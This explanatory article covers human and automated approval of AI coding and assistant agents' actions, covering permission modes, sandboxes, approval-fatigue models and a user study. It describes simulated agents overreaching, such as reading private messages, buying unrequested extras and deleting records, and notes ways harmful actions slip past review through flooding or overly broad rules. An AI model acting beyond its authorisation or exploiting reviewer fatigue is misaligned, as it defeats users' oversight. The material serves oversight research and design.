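# Human Approval of AI Agents' Actions: Speed, Caution and Vague Requests

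## What it means to approve an AI agent's action

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. It can edit files, run commands, send email or spend money, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Because some of these actions do damage when they go wrong, many agents pause before them and wait for a reviewer to allow or deny the next step. The reviewer is usually the person who set the task, but can also be a second AI model. The message the reviewer answers is called an approval request, or a permission prompt in many products.

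When an agent pauses for approval, a person has a chance to catch a mistake. But pauses take time, and someone who has already answered many harmless requests probably reads the next one less closely. Designers therefore have to decide how often agents should stop and what people need to know when they do. Coding agents are useful to study because their makers publish in some detail how the approval systems work.

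### One request from start to finish

A developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in a JavaScript project. The agent edits the code and then proposes running the project's tests with the command `npm test`. No test has run yet, because the model has only written out a proposed action. An ordinary program surrounding the model then handles the proposal. According to Anthropic, this program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Telling the model to be careful changes what it attempts, but not what the program allows.

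The program looks for a standing rule, which is a decision someone made in advance about every action of a given kind. It checks the deny rules, then the rules that require a request for approval, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. A narrower rule gets no priority, so if the developer has denied every command that starts with `aws` (the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud), a rule allowing one harmless `aws` command has no effect. A built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` for listing a folder, needs no permission. `npm test` is not in that set, and in this example no rule mentions it.

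The sandbox also matters, if there is one. A sandbox is a restricted environment: the operating system itself stops a command from reaching files or network addresses outside set limits. When the developer has switched the sandbox on in what Anthropic calls auto-allow mode, `npm test` simply runs, because by default it can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the developer has added. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may propose running it again outside, and then a request can appear under the title "Bash command (unsandboxed)". (Bash is the language of the command line.)

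Suppose the sandbox is off, as it is by default, and the developer has chosen Manual mode, in which a person reviews the agent's requests. A box appears with a short description, "Run the test suite", followed by the command and a question about whether to proceed. The developer has four options: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to "auto mode", where a second model takes over the reviewing; or no.

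A plain yes runs the command once. The "don't ask again" answer also writes a rule into a settings file that applies to later sessions anywhere in the same code repository. The equivalent answer for file edits lasts only until the session ends. A no stops the agent's turn unless the user types a comment with it, in which case the agent receives the comment as the reason and keeps working.

### The usual settings

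Most of the settings that products offer combine two controls, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the guide to the coding agent Codex, distinguishes. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it has to stop and ask.

| Setting | When a person gets a request | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Before almost anything except reading | Manual mode | `untrusted` policy with a read-only sandbox |
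| Approve only outside a sandbox | When an action needs more access than the sandbox gives | Manual mode with auto-allow (shell commands only) | `on-request` policy |
| Standing rules | When a rule demands it, or when no rule settles the matter | Allow, ask and deny rules; `dontAsk` mode refuses whatever would need a request | `granular` policy, which rejects chosen kinds of request |
| Automated review | In exceptional cases | Auto mode | `auto_review` |
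| No approval | Almost never | `bypassPermissions` mode | `never` policy |

A developer in the bottom row, who never sees an approval request, may have a very safe setup or a very reckless one. With the `never` policy, Codex can still keep its sandbox, so the agent works without interruption but within fixed limits. A separate full-access option removes the sandbox as well, and OpenAI advises against it. Anthropic likewise reserves `bypassPermissions` for containers and virtual machines where the agent can do no damage.

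Claude Code's defaults changed quickly in 2026. In May, auto mode was still a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. By September it was the starting mode on three of the company's paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. A developer who installs Claude Code today and changes nothing would probably not see the `npm test` request. In Codex, as of June 2026, requests still went to the user by default.

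These settings can leave users with a poor choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents and found that they tended towards two extremes. At one extreme, frequent requests give the user control but demand a lot of effort. At the other, automated review spares the user that effort but gives them little control and little view of how it decides.

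### Measuring the trade-off

A fair comparison of two settings needs to measure at least the number of requests per task, the time the reviewer spends on them (including time the agent sits idle), the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, and how much of the required work gets done. The miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that get past review. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the system blocks or unnecessarily sends for review.

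In a hypothetical task of 200 actions, two go beyond what the user asked for. A reviewer who approves all 200 unread makes the right decision 99% of the time but misses both bad actions, a miss rate of 100%. A reviewer who denies all 200 catches both, but the agent gets no work done. Reading every request, at ten seconds each, takes 33 minutes. If rules and a sandbox handle 180 of the actions, reading the other 20 takes a little over three minutes. This is an improvement as long as neither bad action is among the 180.

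That last condition can be written down. Let *q* be the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer, let *m* be the share of those that the reviewer lets through, and assume that whatever skips review simply runs. The overall miss rate is then

(1 − *q*) + *q* × *m*

If half the harmful actions run without review and the other half reach a fresh reviewer who lets through one in ten of them, the overall miss rate is 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%. If every action goes to the reviewer, who tires and lets through six in ten of the harmful ones, the miss rate rises to 60%. With a slightly less tired reviewer who lets through five in ten, the rate would be 50%, and the extra requests would have helped.

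Much of the disagreement about approvals is about the values of *m* and *q*. People who favour fewer requests tend to believe that *m* rises steeply with the number of requests, and that a good filter can keep *q* high even with fewer requests. Those who want more careful approval doubt that a filter can do this, or think that better requests would keep *m* low. Both positions need measurements to support them, because neither follows from the arithmetic alone.

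None of the five measures is enough on its own. An agent may make few requests because it has an excellent sandbox or because it has no sandbox at all. The false-alarm rate counts an unnecessary question, which takes ten seconds, the same as an unnecessary block, which can make the task fail. The miss rate counts a lost scratch file the same as an email to the wrong customer. The most quoted number in this area, Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, is also ambiguous, because careful people facing mostly harmless requests would accept about as many as people who press Enter without looking.

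### Four ways to approve without knowing

How often a reviewer misses a problem depends partly on attention and partly on whether the information needed for the decision is available. That information can be missing in four ways, and a fix for one often doesn't help with another.

The most familiar kind of vague request is a loose description. If an agent asks to "clean up old files", the person approving can't tell which files it will remove, from where, or whether they can be recovered. For shell commands, Claude Code prints the actual command under the description, so a reader who knows the command line can compare the two. With other tools there may be less to check. When Codex works through connected apps, OpenAI requires approval for any tool call labelled "destructive", which helps as long as the tool's maker has labelled it correctly.

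The text can also be exact without showing what the command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under "test", and the agent may have edited that file a minute earlier. Deletion commands have the same problem when they refer to a folder by a variable, as in `rm -rf "$VAR"`, because the reader sees the variable's name and not the folder. In auto mode, Anthropic has the reviewing model block such a command if the variable's value appears nowhere in the conversation, and the block lifts once the agent writes out the literal path. Similarly, before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which throws away uncommitted changes, Claude Code checks whether any such changes exist and passes the result to the reviewing model, because the command's text doesn't show this. Clearer prose would not help in these cases, so a person or program has to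 check what the command would run or delete.

Approval can also be batched, so that one answer covers many actions. Approving a plan is the clearest example. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project, writes up the changes it intends to make and waits for an answer. The first option normally approves the plan and switches the session to auto mode. A developer who chooses it has reviewed the plan but will not see the individual edits before they happen.

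A standing rule is also a batched approval, but it lasts longer. Anthropic offers "don't ask again" only when the request can show everything that the answer would allow. This restriction is sensible, but the request shows only a text pattern. A rule that allows `devbox run *`, where devbox is a tool for running other commands in a prepared environment, also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. An allow rule for a command also lets the agent repeat it outside the sandbox without a new request. Even the people who design these systems can misjudge what a pattern allows. In May 2026, Anthropic included `git * main` in a sample list of allow rules for the version-control program git. By October, Claude Code displayed a warning at startup about such rules, because the asterisk also covers an option that makes git run any program the command names.

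The reviewer's reply can also be ambiguous. "Go ahead", in answer to a message that raised three matters, could refer to any of them. Anthropic's auto mode is strict about this. It does not count "you can force-push" as approval, because a force-push overwrites the shared history of a particular branch and the user has not named the branch. Buttons are only somewhat less ambiguous than sentences. Claude Code lets the reviewer attach a comment to a yes, but it runs the action first and then gives the agent the comment along with the result. A developer who selects yes and types "only if the backup has finished" has therefore approved the action unconditionally. A no is ambiguous too, since it can mean "not this command" or "not this whole approach". *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends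 that permission systems let people say which they mean.

### Habituation and automation bias

Even a precise request for a single action fails if nobody reads it. People respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, an effect called habituation. It occurs with smoke alarms and cookie banners as much as with agents' requests. When reviewers are so habituated that they approve requests without examining them, the effect is usually called approval fatigue.

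Concern about ignored permission requests is much older than AI agents. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the screen that Android phones then displayed before installing an app, which listed what the app could access and let the user cancel. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched and interviewed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, about 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Egelman (2012), a co-author, reported in a talk that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

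The laboratory group was small, but it is reassuring that its behavior matched what the larger group reported about themselves. The study does not isolate habituation, because the screen appeared after the user had already picked an app, and some participants may have ignored it from the first day. Its findings also apply only loosely to agents. As Salerno and colleagues point out, the phone studies concerned access to protected resources, whereas a coding agent chooses its commands as it works, and the developer has to judge both what a command will do and whether it belongs to the task. That could make people more attentive, because the requests vary, or less attentive, because each one is harder to judge, and the 2012 data don't show which.

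Automation bias is a separate problem in which people rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion because a machine made it. It doesn't depend on repetition, so it can affect even the first request of the day. In the `npm test` example, the agent under review writes the reassuring description "Run the test suite" itself. Sending fewer requests should reduce habituation but has no obvious effect on automation bias, which may well get stronger after an agent has done good work for a long time.

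Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of that bias, override the system's output and stop it safely (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). Following an amendment in July 2026, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The duties depend on how a system is used, so a coding agent is not covered merely because it is an agent.

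## Mathematical models of a reviewer with limited attention

An approval request takes up time and may prevent harm, so the simplest rule weighs one against the other. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *H* the size of the harm, *r* the probability that the reviewer would stop it, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask whenever

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

Suppose a deletion has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying work that would take ten hours to redo, and the reviewer would catch the mistake nine times in ten. Asking saves an average of 5.4 minutes of rework, so a ten-second question is worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, asking saves about three seconds, which is less time than the question takes, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

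Decision theorists have used this sort of calculation, called the value of information, since the 1960s. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, point to Horvitz's 1999 work on when software should act and when it should consult its user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built the calculation into language-model agents. Before asking a question, the agent estimates how much an answer would improve its final decision, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Those agents asked for missing information, not permission, but the calculation is the same.

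The result depends heavily on the penalties assigned to each mistake. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns 1 for an unnecessary request, 5 for running an action that needed approval, and 50 for running one that should never run, because a missed disaster is much worse than a wasted question. If an action is probably harmless but might be one that should never run, asking incurs a penalty of 1 either way, while not asking incurs an expected penalty of 50 times the probability that it should never run. The agent should therefore ask whenever that probability is above 2%. Few filters can rule out the bad case with 98% confidence when a command is ambiguous. When Turan tested a filter on difficult commands, the policy with the lowest penalty was to ask about almost all of them. The ratio of 50 to 1 is Turan's choice, and a lower ratio would mean fewer requests.

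The analysis so far assumes that the reviewer never tires. Because *r* and *c* are constants, the three-hundredth request of the day gets as careful a reading as the first, and an extra request may waste time but can never let more harm through. Some models vary how often an agent asks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou et al., 2025), for example, sets the timing of confirmations from the agent's error rate. A fatigue model also varies the reviewer's error rate.

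### A reviewer who tires

Turan replaces the constant *r* with a reliability that falls as requests accumulate:

*r*(*l*) = max(r_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of requests the reviewer has already dealt with, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before their attention starts to slip. Until *l* passes *C*, the inner "max" is zero and the reviewer catches every harmful action. After that, each further request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until the chance reaches its floor, r_min, of 0.2 (20%) at 40 requests past capacity.

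Suppose a reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests and an agent sends 200, four of them harmful. The harmful requests arrive after the reviewer has handled 40, 80, 120 and 160 requests. At 40, the reviewer is 15 past capacity and has a 0.7 chance of catching the harmful request. At the other three points, the chance has fallen to its minimum of 0.2. On average, the reviewer catches 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 of the four.

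Now suppose a filter passes only 30 requests to the reviewer and mistakenly lets one of the four harmful actions run without review. The reviewer is never more than five requests past capacity, so they have at least a 0.9 chance of catching each of the remaining three, and the expected number caught is at least 2.7. If the filter missed two harmful actions, the expected number would be at least 1.8, which is still better than reviewing everything. If it missed three, reviewing everything would be better.

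The earlier formula for the overall miss rate implies that more requests make the agent safer only if *q*, the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer, grows by a larger factor than the reviewer's average reliability, 1 − *m*, shrinks. In the illustration, removing the filter raises *q* by a third, from 0.75 to 1, but cuts average reliability from at least 0.9 to about 0.33.

Fatigue also makes unnecessary requests more harmful. While the reviewer's reliability is falling, each request lowers the chance of catching a later harmful action by 0.02. If that action would cause a loss of 50 on Turan's scale, the request adds an expected loss of 1, equal to the loss Turan assigns to the annoyance. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a harmful action among many routine requests.

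### The simulation on 125 actions

To test this on more realistic commands, Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Many are deliberately hard cases. Some hide a destructive command in encoded text, and others look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Turan hand-labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The simulation counts the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous.

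Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model, Anthropic's Haiku, gave the rest a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a chosen threshold ran without review, and the others went to a simulated reviewer who tired according to the formula. Turan varied the threshold and recorded how much danger got through, either because an action scored too low to be reviewed or because the reviewer was too tired to notice.

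| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The main result is that, in all three cases, reviewing about two-thirds of actions was safer than reviewing all of them. This is surprising if you think of each request as an independent check. But the best policy still sent most actions to a person, so this table doesn't support cutting approvals by 90%.

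The high miss rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because two-thirds of the actions in the set are dangerous. Even a perfect filter, which sent the reviewer only the 83 dangerous actions, would overload a person with a capacity of 25, and by the formula about 36% of the danger would still get through. The order of the actions also affects the miss rates. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the list, full review would let through roughly 61%, 51% and 35% at the three capacities. Turan's figures are all higher, probably because the dangerous actions tended to come late.

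The filter was also weak. It could send every dangerous action to the reviewer only by sending nearly every harmless one too. Averaged over all thresholds, about 37% of the actions it allowed were dangerous, compared with 66% expected from random selection. Sonnet, a stronger Anthropic model, reduced this only to 35%. Selective review would look better with a more accurate filter, or with one that could also refuse actions, as Claude Code's deny rules do. Turan's filter can only allow an action or ask about it.

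I would put less weight on the percentages for another reason, which is what "dangerous" covers.

### Disagreement about what counts as risky

The simulation counts each of the 52 actions that need approval as danger let through if a tired reviewer approves it without looking. But a careful reviewer might approve many of them too. For example, Turan puts a command that discards unpushed work in this group, and a developer who wants to discard that work would approve it. For these actions, the simulation measures whether the reviewer paid attention, which is not quite the same as whether harm occurred.

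The labels are one person's judgement. To see how far others might differ, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The cautious and strict reviewers mostly agreed (0.71 on the two-person version of kappa), and the pragmatic one differed from both. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe and so would want to hear about the other 38, whereas the cautious one labelled 45 safe and would want to hear about 80. The majority view matched Turan's labels 74% of the time.

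It isn't clear how far this applies to people, since the three characters were given different attitudes to risk. Human annotators using shared definitions agree more. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, three annotators labelled the same 84 agent actions for safety and all agreed on 70, after some samples whose context was too ambiguous to judge had been removed. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts independently sorted 198 outputs of phone-operating agents into safe, unsafe and incomplete or malformed, with a kappa between 0.69 and 0.85.

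Taking the two sets of results together, I think people can agree on what is risky once somebody has written down what "risky" means. A developer answering a permission prompt usually has no such definition, and two colleagues using the same agent may reasonably want different thresholds. A single miss rate for a product is therefore hard to interpret without a statement of whose judgement set the labels.

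### Where the idea comes from

Turan claims no new mechanism and credits two earlier systems, both from learning to defer, a field in which researchers train a classifier together with a rule for handing difficult cases to a human expert. In the basic version, the machine hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the machine to get it right. The expert's accuracy may vary from case to case but doesn't change over the day.

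Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that last assumption. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases it has already given to the expert and considers that count when it decides on the next one. The simulated experts first warm up and then tire along an S-shaped curve, and only the cases they receive cause fatigue. In one image-labelling task, they start at 70–90% accuracy, peak at 80–100%, and decline towards 40–50%, falling fastest after 50 to 100 images.

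FALCON's advantage over the best older method was larger the faster experts tired. Its lead in accuracy, averaged over every possible division of the work, was 0.8 points when experts barely tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. When experts barely tired, sharing the work between person and machine brought no gain over leaving it all to one of them, so there was no longer a best point in the middle, which is the subject of Turan's result.

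The other system Turan credits is DeCCaF, which Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. It gives each expert a fixed number of cases per batch, such as a working day, and uses a solver to distribute the cases so that the total cost of errors stays low. They tested it on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts. In the main cost setting, missing a fraud was about 17 times as costly as rejecting an honest applicant. DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. The simulated analysts' reliability does not fall as they approach their limit, so an extra case does harm by taking a place that another case could have had.

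The difference between FALCON and DeCCaF affects how approvals should be designed. If reviewers have a hard daily limit, an agent should rank its actions and use the day's requests for the riskiest. If reviewers tire gradually, even early requests make their later decisions less reliable, and there is no obvious point at which the agent should stop asking.

### When time is short

A reviewer can also miss more under load without being tired at all. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI-written drafts while other work waits in line. A rational reviewer in this position skips any draft whose estimated risk of error is below

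θ / (κ × *K*)

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, κ measures how quickly checking reduces the remaining risk, and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. As the queue grows, each minute of checking holds up more work, so θ rises and the reviewer skips more. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets slower, and the cut-off moves from 11% to 33%. The reviewer then passes a draft with a one in four chance of error without reading it, at just the time when such drafts are more frequent. A rest break would not fix this, though a second reviewer might.

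Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person, whose answers they assume are always correct. The drawback of asking a question is that it delays the other agents' questions. Suppose two agents are both stuck, the person is available half the time, and the penalty for delay is 4 per period for one task and 1 for the other. Answering the urgent question first makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2. A policy that counts this kind of delay against each question reduced the total penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

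The model also implies that an agent with other useful work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. An agent with nothing else to do may be better off looking for the answer itself first. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of an agent, even when the person's time is the only concern.

### Do people tire like this?

The claim that more requests can reduce safety follows from the assumed curve. Turan acknowledges choosing the slope and the floor without fitting them to data on people, and changing them can reverse the conclusion. If reliability in the earlier illustration with 200 requests fell by 0.2 percentage points per request instead of 2, a reviewer who saw every request would catch about 3.4 of the four harmful actions. With the filter that loses one of the four, the reviewer could catch at most 3.

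Turan's curve is steeper than the human data that FALCON's developers used as a check. In that 1997 mammography study, the rate at which radiologists correctly recalled patients fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 falls from 100% to 20% after 65 reviews. But Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which is too generous. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites an undercover test in which airport baggage screening staff missed more than 70% of mock weapons and explosives.

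Taylor-Phillips and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence against a steep curve. They analysed the work of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. Over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers the experts detected did not fall. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because there were fewer false alarms. Someone who saw only the reading times and recall rates would probably have mistaken this pattern for approval fatigue.

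These were trained specialists who set their own pace and chose their own breaks, and reading mammograms was the task they had sat down to do. A developer whose agent interrupts them for the fortieth time is in a different position. Performance can also decline in radiology. *Fatigue in radiology* (2019), an earlier review by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, describes an analysis of 2.9 million examinations in which longer shifts and heavier workloads were associated with more major discrepancies between readings. In a smaller study of trainees on shifts of more than ten hours, major discrepancies rose from 1% of reports to 2% in the last two hours. Long days do seem to matter, but neither result looks much like a collapse after 65 cases.

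*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) avoids the problem by not assuming a curve. Its system follows an expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, so it can pick up improvement, such as after a lunch break, as well as decline. It did better than methods that ignore time, though again with simulated experts. Such a record is hard to get for approvals, because usage logs may show people scrutinising less as they go on but don't mark which approvals were mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that reviewers can be overloaded long before an accident happens, so waiting for one isn't enough either.

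An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly vary how many requests each reviewer gets, plant a few actions known to be harmful at random positions, and record how many the reviewers catch early and late. Airport security similarly adds simulated threats to X-ray images. The planted actions would have to be rare, because people search less and decide sooner that nothing is wrong when they seldom see a target. Showing the same requests to two people in opposite orders, as the English mammography trial did, would help distinguish fatigue from a difficult batch near the end. Researchers would also need to test the filter on the same requests to measure what share of the harmful actions it misses.

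If reviewers catch harmful actions nearly as reliably at request 150 as at request 10, the main benefit of sending fewer requests is saving time. If a filter fails to send the reviewer a quarter of the harmful actions, reviewing everything is less safe than filtering only when the extra requests reduce the reviewer's average reliability by more than a quarter.

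## Experiments on when people are asked to approve

Yan (2026) ran a small version of such an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day, and Yan varied how many of its actions they had to approve. The planted actions were examples of overreach, in which the agent went beyond what the user had asked for. No attacker was involved, and most of these actions could pass as helpful.

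### A simulated day with 18 actions

The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each imagined having a general assistant with access to email, calendar, banking and transport. In this scenario, the assistant sorted their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon, and finished their trip plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport.

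The other seven were overreach. The assistant proposed to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read recent bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- With per-action approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
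- With model-filtered approval, an Anthropic model had judged every action before the study, and participants decided only on the ten that it had not cleared. All seven overreach actions were among the ten, so none could run unseen.
- With standing rules, participants began by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

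All three groups saw the same plain descriptions, with the amount, recipient or data involved, so differences in wording can't explain the results.

| | Per-action approval | Model-filtered approval | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests shown, on average | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
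| Approval of the overreach actions shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-filtered group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary work got done in every group, so participants were not just denying every action.

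The rules cut the number of requests by about 40%. They may also have saved time, but the estimated saving of 13 seconds is uncertain, with a range from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Participants in this group spent about 98 seconds each answering requests, which leaves roughly 31 seconds for writing the rules. If they reused the rules on a second, similar day, they would need about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for per-action approval. Yan expects savings to build up this way, but no one in the study had a second day.

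### Why most of the rules were "ask"

Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask me first" for all four categories. An "ask me first" rule postpones the decision until the agent proposes something, as per-action approval already does.

Part of the explanation is that the categories were broad. A "never" rule on spending would have stopped the assistant from paying for the ride to the airport, and an "allow" rule would have let it buy the lounge pass. Participants seem to have anticipated this. Before the simulated day, they answered two example questions in each category, such as whether the assistant should pay a small necessary fee on its own and whether it should buy an optional extra nobody had asked for. In 66 cases, a participant answered the two examples differently,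 and 53 of those became "ask" rules. In another 52, the participant wanted to be asked both times, and 51 became "ask" rules, so "ask" was a reasonable summary of the answers behind these rules.

Broad categories are only part of the explanation. Both actions involving private data were overreach, and both examples in that category described the assistant looking at something the user hadn't asked it to open. Yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". If everyone had chosen "never", the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%, without losing any necessary action. Participants couldn't have known that, however. A real assistant sometimes has a good reason to read a user's messages, and someone writing a permanent rule might well want to leave room for that.

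There was also some reluctance to make "never" or "do it automatically" a rule. In 22 cases, a participant had given one of these answers for both examples, but only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule. Nearly all the rest led to "ask".

### What happened when the assistant asked

The 35 participants with standing rules faced a total of 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The assistant asked for approval for the other 199, and participants approved 133 and denied 66. The assistant therefore carried out 148 overreach actions, of which participants had approved 133 (90%) when asked.

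The shortfall therefore came mostly from how these participants answered the requests, rather than from the rules themselves. If they had approved the requests at the same rate as people with per-action approval, about 40%, their group would have blocked roughly 61% of overreach, slightly more than the per-action group did.

Some of those answers went against what the same people had said a few minutes earlier. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a matching example before the task, chosen an "ask" rule, and then received a request for that kind of overreach. Participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have been careless, or they may have changed their minds once they saw the actual case, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

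The 40.3% and 66.8% figures are also not directly comparable, because everyone with per-action approval saw all seven overreach actions, whereas participants with standing rules saw only those for which they had chosen "ask". Those with the firmest objections had often chosen "never", so their denials weren't counted. This probably inflates the 66.8%, but it can't account for the whole difference. When automatic outcomes are included, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 participants with standing rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 with per-action approval (35%). The overall blocking rates also avoid this problem, because they cover all seven actions for every participant.

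The reason people approved more under their own rules is unknown. Writing a rule may have made them feel that the assistant was already under control, so that a request looked like the system working as intended. Or overreach may be easier to spot among many plainly necessary actions. With per-action approval, participants also approved an inbox search and a calendar entry, and a request to read their private messages may have stood out against those. Neither explanation has direct support in the data. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor measure of how well protected they were.

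Yan proposes several changes to standing rules. Before a user chooses "ask", the interface could show examples of actions that will need approval and estimate how often requests will appear. After someone has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, the software could suggest a rule for that recipient only. For actions that are easy to reverse, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. These proposals follow sensibly from the results, but the study did not test them.

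### Fewer requests without better blocking

If fatigue were the main problem, people who received fewer requests should have judged them more carefully. The best test compares per-action with model-filtered approval, because both groups saw the same seven overreach actions, one among 18 requests and the other among 10. The group with fewer requests approved slightly more overreach, 46% against 40%. With groups this small the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the shorter list helped.

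This doesn't refute the fatigue argument, because 18 requests is too few to test it. On Turan's assumed curve, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests would not yet be tiring by the end of the day. A reviewer with a capacity of 10 would still have an 86% chance of catching a harmful action on the last request. Yan's groups were too small to detect a decline of that size reliably.

Yan's participants were about as fresh as reviewers get, yet with per-action approval they still let through two in five of the overreach actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who made just 12 decisions using conventional approval requests let through 55% of the unsafe ones. Reducing the number of requests can prevent reviewers from getting worse, but it can't correct the mistakes they make from the start.

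To improve safety at this scale as well as save time, a filter would have to block some overreach itself or help people judge the remaining actions.

### How far to trust the numbers

Yan decided which actions counted as overreach, and participants did not always agree. With per-action approval, 88% of participants allowed the call to the airport. Under standing rules, all 31 people who received that request approved it. Many users would probably be glad of such a call, so it seems harsh to count approving it as a failure of oversight. The approval rates for the other six actions were 32% with per-action approval, 40% with the filter and 61% under standing rules. The pattern is the same without the call, although the miss rate for fresh reviewers looks less alarming.

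Travel insurance raises the same difficulty, since a person who approves it may want it. Approving the permanent deletion of a work record is harder to defend, but the timesheet and the $12 were both fictional. People may approve more freely than they would in real life because they have nothing to lose, but they may also deny more because they know they are in a study about supervising an assistant.

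Some of the assignment to groups was also not random. The first 100 submissions left 94 participants after exclusions, only 16 of whom had standing rules. Yan then recruited more people for that group alone, which could have distorted the comparison if they differed from the other participants. But in the original sample, the standing-rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the per-action group, a larger gap than in the full sample. The later recruits therefore did not create the effect, although 16 people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

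The study's design favored standing rules in one respect, because Yan fixed in advance which actions belonged to which category, whereas a working product has to sort them itself. In a separate test on 120 software tools, Yan had a language model do the sorting from each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and simulated a "never" rule for every category. With the model's labels, the rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. An actual rule could therefore let through actions that the user had firmly decided to forbid. This problem is separate from the overly broad rules that people write in real use.

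### Checking after a run of steps

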